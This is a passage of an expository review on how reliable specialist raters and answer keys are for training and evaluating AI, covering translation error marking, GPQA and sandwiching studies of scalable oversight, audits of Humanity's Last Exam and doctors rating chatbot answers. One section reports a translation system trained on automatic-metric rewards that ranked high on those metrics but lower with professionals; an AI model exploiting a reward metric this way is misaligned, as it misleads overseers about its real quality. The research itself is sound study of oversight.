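Professional error marking is still the standard, usually in a simpler form. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Error Span Annotation, in which professional translators marked errors as minor or major without classifying them, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. Two of the competition's 16 language pairs kept the full MQM scheme. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that WMT's raters again left out the error types in 2026 and marked 561,481 errors. MQM also remains in use outside the competition. Professional annotators for *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) followed guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues.

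The newest version of the procedure shows raters several translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators working from English to Japanese. Showing three translations together instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. But the raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so closer agreement may not mean they noticed more. The human translation rose from fifth of ten to third, which suggests that the rating procedure can affect the ranking even when every rater is a professional.

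Human translations have lost their lead as machine translation has improved. *REBEAL* (2026) found that the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in WMT's MQM ratings for 2022 and 2023. In 2024, human translations ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth. In 2025, they reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. WMT has also stopped relying on new human translations as references for automatic metrics. It told 2026 entrants that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

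These results partly answer one objection to the 2021 study, that translators might favour the habits of their own profession. Simple loyalty can't explain why professionals now often prefer machine translations. Professionals may still share tastes, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the low ranks of human translations could reflect raters' preferences in style and wording. Raters can use the source text to check whether a name is wrong, but not to decide how freely a translator should reword a sentence. If translators all learned the same convention, they would treat it as correct when marking errors.

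### From error marks to rewards

Translators can't score every sentence a system produces in training, so developers use automatic metrics. One of these, xCOMET, was trained on MQM-style error marks to predict a translation's score and where its errors are. It can serve as a reward model, although it was trained on those marks instead of choices between answers. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, similarly uses a trained quality model in place of human preferences.

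An automatic metric can agree with professionals much less than they agree with each other. In the *Beyond Prompts* comparison, a version of xCOMET found 18.3% of the errors that professional linguists had marked, while another professional found 46.8%. The metric agreed with the professionals about which translation was better for 58.3% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for another professional. A combination of three large language models found 60.3% of the errors at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation, but it matched the professionals' choice of translation for only 69.3% of pairs.

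Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entrant in WMT's 2025 competition, was trained with xCOMET and an LLM judge as its rewards. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but professional translators generally ranked it lower. For English to Icelandic, they gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its training explains the discrepancy, and they saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had also used metrics in training or to choose between outputs. The automatic ranking included metrics closely related to the rewards used to train Shy-hunyuan-MT.

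## GPQA: science questions that specialists answer and skilled outsiders do not

A rater who doubts an answer about quantum mechanics or organic chemistry can search the scientific literature, but may not know what to look for or how to apply it. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) used a test called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to measure how well capable people without the right training can answer such questions by searching.

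### Writing questions that a search engine can't answer

Rein and colleagues hired 61 freelancers who held a PhD, or were studying for one, in biology, physics or chemistry. The freelancers wrote four-option multiple-choice questions in their own specialties. A specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another specialist tried the new version. Three people with the same level of training in other fields then attempted it. These outsiders could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

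The payment scheme gave everyone a reason to try. Specialists and outsiders earned bonuses for correct answers. Question writers earned bonuses when specialists got their questions right and when outsiders got them wrong. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

The freelancers wrote 546 questions. Specialists answered 65% of them correctly and outsiders 34%, while blind guessing would give 25%. Rein and colleagues then removed some of the weaker questions, leaving a main set of 448, and chose the best 198 for a subset called Diamond, which most AI developers now use.

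The outsiders did badly partly because question writers had to make the wrong options plausible. The writers also had to explain why each one was tempting but false. In a physics question, for instance, a wrong option might be the result of using a familiar formula where it doesn't hold. An outsider who finds that formula online and applies it carefully will get the wrong answer and feel sure of it. Language models also tend to produce wrong answers that look right, so people who rate their output face a similar difficulty.

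### What the outsiders' choices would teach a reward model

GPQA questions have four options, whereas preference data usually compares two answers. Four-option results can be roughly converted to two-option choices by assuming that the relative popularity of two options stays the same when the other two are removed, which is the Bradley–Terry rule extended to longer lists. Outsiders chose the correct option 34% of the time and each wrong option 22% of the time on average. Given only the correct option and a typical wrong one, they would choose correctly 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.22), or 61%, of the time. Specialists would do so 85% of the time. A reward model trained on the outsiders' choices would score the correct answer 0.44 higher than the wrong one, compared with 1.72 higher if trained on the specialists' choices.

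On average, outsiders would therefore reward the false answer in about four comparisons out of ten. On some questions, many of them would make the same error. For example, if 30% of outsiders choose the correct option and 45% choose the same tempting wrong one, they would favor the wrong one in 60% of comparisons between the two.

Looking things up can also make raters more confident in wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. After checking, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

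### A gap that is partly built in

Rein and colleagues wanted questions that specialists could answer and outsiders could not, and they paid question writers extra for producing them. A large gap between the two groups therefore partly reflects the writers' success. The gap is wider in the Diamond subset because it includes only questions for which the specialists' answers supported the official one and most outsiders answered incorrectly.

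Keeping only the questions that most outsiders miss lowers the outsiders' scores even when those questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose every question is equally hard, and any outsider has a 34% chance of getting it right. If three outsiders try each question and the researchers keep only those that at most one of them answers correctly, the three will average 20% on the remaining questions, although a new outsider would still score 34%. On GPQA's Diamond subset, the outsiders' actual accuracy was about 22%.

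The same filter also inflates the specialists' 81.3% score on Diamond. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI hired its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The two groups may also have differed in skill or effort, but selecting questions this way would produce a drop.

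GPQA therefore shows that on some questions, intelligence, time and a search engine don't replace training, but it can't show how often such questions turn up in feedback data. Wu and Aji chose questions that any member of the public could judge, while GPQA was designed to be hard for anyone but specialists. Requests to chatbots fall somewhere between, and a developer would have to sample them to find out where.

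### Specialists as the check on everyone else

Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One way to study it is "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe three roles:

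- The model has most of the knowledge that a task needs but can't be relied on to use it properly.
- Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts.
- Experts stay out of the way until the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

This setup is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the non-experts and the experts. The non-experts represent the people who may one day have to supervise a system more capable than any human, and the experts identify mistakes that nobody would notice in that situation.

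The design assumes that the experts are right. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation an upper bound on the quality of supervision that people can give the model. If the experts share a false belief, non-experts will appear to succeed only if they get the false answer from the model.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using existing answer keys in place of experts, so their experiment assumes the keys are correct. Participants who could chat with a model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, both on exam questions and on questions about long stories they had little time to read. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted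 the model's answer, a strategy that fails when raters don't know the subject.

Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 online participants questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Researchers still use sandwiching. For instance, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts steer a model that writes software plans, and the goal is to match the results of expert supervision.

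### How often the specialists were wrong

Specialists disagreed with the official answer 35% of the time across all 546 questions. After seeing the question writer's explanation, they described a mistake of their own in a quarter of these cases. Counting those answers as agreement raises the specialists' score from 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). The remaining 26% consists of faulty questions, mistakes that specialists didn't recognise and gaps in their knowledge. Rein has suggested treating this figure as an upper limit on the share of faulty questions, and expects the share in Diamond to be much smaller.

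For the adjustment, Rein and colleagues reread only the answers that differed from the official one, so they could miss specialists who matched it for a bad reason. One physics question contained misused terminology and a mistake in a formula. A specialist pointed out the terminology, but others could still work out which option the author meant. A fault like this leaves the official answer usable, but a mistaken belief shared by the author and the checkers would not. The checking procedure can make questions based on such shared beliefs more common in the final set.

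As an invented example, suppose 10% of the questions in a pool have a wrong official answer, and specialists give the official answer to 70% of the rest. The researchers keep only the questions where two specialists both give the official answer.

| Source of the wrong official answer | Chance that another specialist gives it | Faulty questions before the check | Faulty questions after the check |
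|---|---|---|---|
| The author's own mistake | 25% | 10% | 1.4% |
| A belief common in the field | 90% | 10% | 16% |

Review by other specialists removes most of the question writers' individual mistakes. But when the whole field is mistaken, specialists agree on the false answer more readily than they agree on the answers to difficult but sound questions, so the review throws out more sound questions than faulty ones. GPQA's results don't show how many of its questions, if any, have a false answer that the whole field accepts.

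Later audits have not settled the matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design to look for suspicious patterns in models' answers to 19,164 questions from many benchmarks. It flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of all the questions. On the flagged Diamond questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on one of the options marked wrong. Either the official answer is wrong or that option is plausible enough to mislead strong models, and only a specialist could tell which. No specialists were available for the audit, so elsewhere in the analysis it counted all GPQA answers as correct.

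*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher, estimates that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective. It relied heavily on AI models as judges, and its published summary gives conflicting figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark which it also audited. Its estimate is also hard to compare with the other audit's, because it counts missing information and copying errors as well as wrong answers. The best current models give the official answer to nearly every Diamond question, so if a quarter of the questions are defective, most of the defects don't prevent those models from choosing the official answer.

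### When models outscore the specialists

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when Rein and colleagues released it, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 scored 78%, outscoring the experts the company had hired. OpenAI cautioned that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a person with a PhD in every respect.

By 2026, the best models scored well above human experts on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed a top score of 95.45% in September, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 of 198 questions. It shows the specialists' 65% beside this score, but that figure comes from the full set of 546 questions. The fair comparison is with expert scores on Diamond itself, which were 70% for OpenAI's experts and an inflated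 81.3% for the original ones.

Some of the last few points on GPQA may not measure scientific ability. Rein argues that once a model's score exceeds the share of sound questions, further gains come from predicting the question writers' mistakes. A model could also gain these points because it learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks, or because it saw the official answers during training.

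For a developer hiring specialists, the comparison between authors and checkers matters more than the models' exact scores. An author chooses the topic, knows the answer in advance and has time to revise. An annotator faces someone else's question without preparation, as GPQA's checkers did. The checkers missed a quarter to a third of the official answers, many through slips of the sort that hidden test items can expose. *DeepFact* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers planted altered sentences among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports. They called the specialists' verification unreliable, although the specialists confirmed the planted answers once they saw them.

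A single specialist's label can now be worse than the answer it is meant to correct. Suppose a model is right on 96% of questions and a specialist on 70%, assuming that the official answers are true and the two err independently. When exactly one of them is right, the model is right 91% of the time, so training on the specialist's verdict in those cases would mostly penalise correct answers. Real errors are not independent, however. A specialist who reads the model's reasoning may do better than one who answers alone, or may defer to it, as Hwang and colleagues' near-experts often did.

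Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and considers it obsolete to build benchmarks from short text questions that experts answer better than models. One replacement it suggests is unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. A program can verify a solution without containing more knowledge than the model that found it, and the result doesn't depend on what people in the field believe. Few of the questions that people ask doctors or lawyers can be checked this way.

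## Humanity's Last Exam: errors in answers written by specialists

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2025 as a harder successor to tests like GPQA. Specialists wrote both the questions and the reference answers used to score models. Several groups have since checked those answers, and their audits show what kinds of mistakes specialists make in their own subjects.

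### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues report in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author of the paper.

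Each writer submitted a question, an answer and a written solution. Before any reviewer saw the question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

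Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the remaining questions in two rounds. In the first, one to three people scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to keep, looking for ones that were precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up. But they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, whereas GPQA's checkers had to work out each answer themselves.

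### Why the filter collects wrong answers

The software could only compare a model's answer with the writer's. A question the writer had answered correctly passed only if the models got it wrong. If the writer's answer was wrong, the question passed unless a model made the same mistake, so it passed even when the models answered correctly.

The organisers' totals show how strong this effect could be. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong reference answer that no model ever gave, all 3,500 would get through. The models would have solved 86% of the 66,500 attempts with correct answers, leaving another 9,500 to get through. Wrong answers would then make up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers, more than five times their original share. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably rewordings of earlier ones, so the real effect may have been weaker. But a writer who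 wanted the prize could also have used rewording to make the models fail by making a question ambiguous instead of harder.

The filter should have the opposite effect on false beliefs that a whole field holds. Models learn from that field's textbooks and papers, so they will usually repeat the false belief and match the reference answer, which gets the question rejected. The accepted questions should therefore contain many individual mistakes by their writers and few that are common in the field.

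Later audits confirm that flawed questions cluster among those that models miss. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, examined 98 of the exam's physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grading software in four and the model in eight. They could see the model's responses, which may have swayed some verdicts. Reviewers of *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, audited 40 questions and wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest and 5 of the other 20.

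### The chemistry and biology audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the answers to the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. An AI agent searched the research literature for evidence on each answer and solution, and human specialists then reviewed 150 of the questions. Published evidence directly contradicted 44 of the 150 reference answers, or 29%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Another 29 answers depended on assumptions or opinion, and 77 held up.

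One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest percentage of all terrestrial matter in 2002. The reference answer was oganesson, element 118, which is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid and to react more readily than a noble gas should. It also pointed out that published figures for the noble gases in terrestrial matter omit oganesson, which would make radon the rarest.

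The writer's answer is defensible if every atom counts and an element's column in the periodic table determines whether it is a noble gas. The question seems to be a trick that depends on an unstated definition, and it doesn't suggest that the writer held a false belief about chemistry. The objection also rests partly on calculation, because nobody has had enough oganesson to see whether it is a gas.

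The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* noted that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. A reviewer can spot a vague question in that time, but can rarely find a paper that contradicts the answer.

### The organisers' estimate

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues made their own estimate, using more than one specialist reviewer per question, that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's public answers, or about 385 questions. The figure was about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that they reviewed in response to the audit. They estimated that with only one reviewer per question, it would have been about 25%, so a lone reviewer evidently raises many objections that other specialists don't share.

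They also gave reasons why an outside auditor might reject a sound question. Some questions draw on hands-on research experience that is hard to find in print. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, whereas an auditor may look for a source that supports the answer without comparing it to the other options. Both reasons are partly convincing. A chemist may know from laboratory experience that a published reaction rarely works. But an exam can't safely use a writer's private experience as a reference answer if nobody else can check it. Phan and colleagues announced a second version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, which they would keep updating as people reported errors.

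### Corrected versions and other exams

FutureHouse released a set of 149 chemistry and biology questions from the exam that had passed its checks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with two outside teams of specialists, AI models and a final round of expert adjudication. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Fewer than three-quarters of the answers are wrong, because about half the reference answers were valid among the 1,832 questions that failed the first check. Many of the revisions corrected only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score.

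OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original versions of the exam's text-only questions and 43.3% on the revised versions. Where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Part of that gain may come from the revision method, because models proposed some of the corrections. If the specialists favoured those proposals, scores would rise whether or not the corrections were right.

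Two groups examined the physics questions and found very different error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, found an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of 99 questions (16%). Ansari and colleagues rejected 86 of 202 (43%). Their rate is higher because they also rejected questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption. It could still be too low, because they audited only questions that the model had failed and so would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model agreed with.

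Older exams seem to contain fewer errors. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered from the internet. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 questions in each subject, producing a corrected set called MMLU-Redux, and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors. MedQA consists of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab, Tu and colleagues had at least three US doctors relabel each question in its test set. They judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for use: 3.8% lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong reference answer and 0.7% were ambiguous.

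| Questions | Who checked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | Answer contradicts published evidence | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all public questions | Phan and colleagues | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
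| Humanity's Last Exam, 99 physics questions | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Wrong or unphysical answer | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 202 physics questions | Ansari and colleagues | Any flaw in the question or answer | 43% |
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | Any error | 6.5% |
| MedQA | Saab and colleagues | Wrong, ambiguous or incomplete | 7.4% |

MMLU and MedQA were not filtered to keep only questions that models got wrong, so their lower rates fit the argument about filtering. But their questions are also much easier and come mostly from material written for human students, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

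### Slips, ambiguity, old knowledge and shared beliefs

Most of the errors that auditors describe are slips or unclear questions. Zhai and colleagues corrected a question about a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, the loss of a nerve that moves the eye. The writer had located the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the right answer was the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Any neurology textbook would confirm this. In a physics question, the writer had mixed up three energies and got a negative value for one that must be positive.

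Questions are often ambiguous because the writer left out a convention that seemed too obvious to mention. A question in CritPt, another physics test written by specialists, asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without giving the model's equation. Physicists write that equation with either of two standard sets of operators, one half the size of the other. Each term multiplies two operators, so the two versions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues fixed the question by writing out the equation. In a test of condensed matter theory, also written by expert researchers, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one more.

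Outdated knowledge seems to be rarer. Zhai and colleagues have a category for questions that later theoretical results invalidate, but it is not the leading problem in any subject. None of their 19 categories covers a false belief the field still holds.

| Kind of error | Do models usually match the writer's answer? | Does the model filter keep it? | Can an auditor find it in the literature? |
|---|---|---|---|
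| Slip | No | Usually | Usually |
| Ambiguous question | Depends on how they read it | Often | Often |
| Outdated knowledge | Less often as newer papers accumulate | Often | Yes, if newer work turns up |
| Belief common in the field | Yes | Rarely | No |

The entries in this table are inferences from how the filter and audits work, since nobody has sorted the exam's errors this way. An auditor often can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether its writer was careless, out of date or mistaken about the subject.

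Another competent specialist could have caught most of the errors that auditors found, given enough time. This gives developers who collect expert feedback a reason to use independent checks and longer reviews. The finding doesn't show that specialists rarely share false beliefs, because the filter removes many questions based on such beliefs, and auditors can't recognise the ones that remain.

### Errors that the literature contains

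An audit against the literature measures how far an answer departs from what the field has published. A departure is an error if the literature is right, but if the literature is wrong, the auditor will pass a false answer that agrees with it and flag a true one that doesn't. If the exam had existed in 1980, an auditor would have rejected an answer that blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium.

Suppose the literature is wrong about 30 questions in a hypothetical set of 1,000. The question writers repeat its mistake on 25 of them and give the true answer on five. They also make their own mistakes on 280 of the other questions. An auditor who knows the literature perfectly flags 285 answers, which are those 280 mistakes and the five true answers that contradict the literature. If the organisers replace all 285 with the answer in the literature, the number of wrong answers falls from 305 to 30.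 The exam is now much better, but a second audit would find none of the remaining errors, because the whole field shares them.

Zhai and colleagues make this reliance on the literature explicit by defining one kind of faulty reasoning as steps that "contradict established facts or accepted knowledge". This rule is sensible for correcting an exam, since auditors can't rerun every experiment behind an answer, but it treats accepted knowledge as true.

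One of their corrections shows how this rule can count against practical experience. The question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece of it. The chance of accepting a piece is

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two probabilities are those that the checking model and the drafting model give to that piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The writer answered that it would be below 1, because graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, and these round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. Their answer is right about the algorithm, but the original may describe what an engineer would see on a real machine. The question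 did not make clear which was wanted, and the auditors chose the textbook reading.

### Errors that models and proof checkers exposed

Another way to check an expert's answer is to derive it again and examine any disagreement. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and graded only their final answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was right on 49 of 50. Several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong because the physicists' own solutions contained mistakes, which the model had found. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have copied the answers from a paper. Chandra and colleagues also kept problems that agents could solve, which avoids the selection effect in Humanity's Last Exam.

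A disagreement between a theoretical physicist and a model is useful because both can show their working, and a third person can look for the faulty step. But people look only where the answers differ, so they miss any mistake that the physicist and the model share.

Formal proof is a stricter test, because a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, working under the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

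Mathematicians could miss these errors because a referee for a long paper usually follows the main idea, trusts the theorems it cites and skips steps that look routine. A referee who already believes the result has less reason to work through a tedious special case. A proof checker requires the special case to be written out and traces every cited theorem back to a proof or an axiom. Here, the experts were right about the theorem even though parts of their published proof were faulty.

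A checker can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone enters a wrong definition, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

This check applies most fully to mathematics and parts of computer science. Programmers can prove that software meets a written specification, but not that the specification is what their customers need. In theoretical physics, a checker can confirm that a result follows from certain assumptions, but only experiments can show whether those assumptions describe nature. Most answers in medicine, biology and psychology can't be proved this way, because no set of axioms implies that a drug prevents strokes or that a patient has depression. Legal questions often depend on how a court will read a statute,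 which a checker can't derive from the text alone. In medicine, the closest equivalent is to see what happens to patients, but doctors usually have to rate a chatbot's advice before anyone knows the outcome.

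## Doctors and psychiatrists rating medical answers

When people can't see how medical advice turns out, they have to judge it by reading it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well the public does this. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians then rated each AI answer as accurate (3 points), maybe accurate (2) or inaccurate (1). Shekar and colleagues put answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points in a high-accuracy group and the remaining 44% in a low-accuracy group.

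In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written it. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. The difference between the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy AI answers could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups of AI answers could have been too, so the participants did not reliably notice the problems physicians had found in the low-accuracy answers.

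Clearer writing might explain these ratings. Participants found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors had typed carelessly, and one doctor's advice on taping fingers for American football contained several misspellings. Length doesn't explain the ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

However, answers in the "low accuracy" group were not always false. The physicians chose "maybe" for advice that was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and an answer with three maybes and one yes went into this group even though no physician had called any of it wrong. Some participants who accepted such answers may have been right to do so.

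### When physicians know that an AI wrote the answer

The four physicians knew they were rating AI answers. To test whether this affected the ratings, Shekar and colleagues had three of them also rate the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians rated the same material with the source hidden. Each answer received three ratings in each condition, for a maximum of 9 points.

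| Source of the answer | Accuracy of AI answers | Accuracy of doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 8.11 | 8.24 |
| Shown | 7.00 | 8.12 |

Physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated the AI answers about as accurate as the doctors'. The AI answers scored 1.11 points lower with a different group of three physicians who knew the source, as if one of the three had changed a yes to a maybe on every answer. The doctors' answers scored only 0.12 points lower with that group, so general strictness can't explain the drop. But with only three physicians in the group, one or two who distrusted AI could have produced much of the effect.

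This result also weakens the experiment on lay readers. The physicians who sorted the answers into high and low accuracy knew that an AI had written them. If they had not known, they would probably have put fewer answers in the low-accuracy group, and the lay readers' trust would look less misplaced.

Laypeople's ratings also depend on who they think wrote an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the trustworthiness of high-accuracy AI answers at 4.55 out of 5 when the answers were labeled as written by a doctor, and 4.10 when they were labeled as written by AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a study of replies on an online forum, found that participants rated answers as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had.

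Physicians' prejudice against AI does less harm in preference data when models wrote both answers. If a physician takes one point off each score, the difference between the scores stays the same, and the reward model learns only from that difference. The prejudice matters more when physicians compare a model's answer with a colleague's, or when they label single answers as accurate or inaccurate.

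### Whether doctors reward length and polish

The best-known comparison of doctors' and chatbots' answers seems to suggest that medical professionals prefer longer ones. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's answers were typically about 211 words long, compared with about 52 for the doctors'.

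The professionals may have liked the extra length, the extra content or the kinder tone. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), who ran their own comparison in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, point out that Ayers and colleagues did not check the answers for factual accuracy. In both studies, the evaluators were also co-authors.

A later survey got almost the same result from a wider group. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians, mostly in North America, Africa and Asia, to rank unlabelled answers to questions from the same forum. GPT-4's answer beat the verified doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices would score GPT-4's answers about 1.30 higher than the doctors'. Physicians at every level of experience ranked the human answers last, although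 only nine had practised for more than 15 years. Brooks and colleagues told participants there was no right or wrong order and did not check their rankings against any reference answer.

Doctors on Reddit are volunteers who often reply in a few sentences, and a longer answer can be medically better. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* analysed the wording of the doctors' and the chatbot's answers and found that the chatbot's contained more medical and emotional information, encouraged follow-up more and had a clearer structure. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten studies, also found that raters judged AI answers significantly more empathetic in five of six direct comparisons, and that the AI answers were longer and contained more information.

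A physiotherapy study shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers to one question from a German health forum. The physiotherapist's reply, about 55 words long, recommended a back care programme but no specific exercises. ChatGPT's answer had about 290 words, with numbered sections, bullet points and instructions for each exercise. Of 224 survey participants, 86% rated the AI answer as more empathic overall and 87% as easier to understand. Over a third of participants had a degree in a health-related field, but a professional background in health made no significant difference to these preferences.

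Three practising physiotherapists also preferred the AI answer. They gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and 3 for clinical accuracy, while the human reply got 2 for both. The higher accuracy rating could be the effect that Wu and Aji found among graduates, who rated longer answers as more accurate even when neither answer contained an error. But the physiotherapists may have had good clinical reasons for marking down a reply without any exercises. Schulz and colleagues say that they can't separate the effect of communication quality from that of length and layout. They also tested only one question and always showed the human reply first.

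None of these comparisons isolated the effect of length, which would require giving doctors a concise and a padded version of an answer with the same medical content. The closest is Shekar and colleagues' test with hidden sources, where the answers were of similar length and physicians showed no preference for AI. But that test used a much weaker model than GPT-4, so the AI answers may have been worse.

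Answers from newer chatbots have also been rated above doctors' forum replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside doctors' Reddit replies. The doctors' replies received significantly more negative ratings on every quality except the use of references.

### Longer answers that lost

Krichevsky and colleagues found the opposite preference when the questions were harder and the doctors' answers more careful. They used 70 consecutive enquiries that a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School received in 2023, nearly all from physicians asking about particular patients. Staff at the centre had drafted each answer and discussed it with a senior physician. ChatGPT 3.5 answered the same enquiries in German, with a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's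 answers.

Three evaluators compared the answers: a first-year resident, a resident with four years' experience and a clinical pharmacologist with 23.

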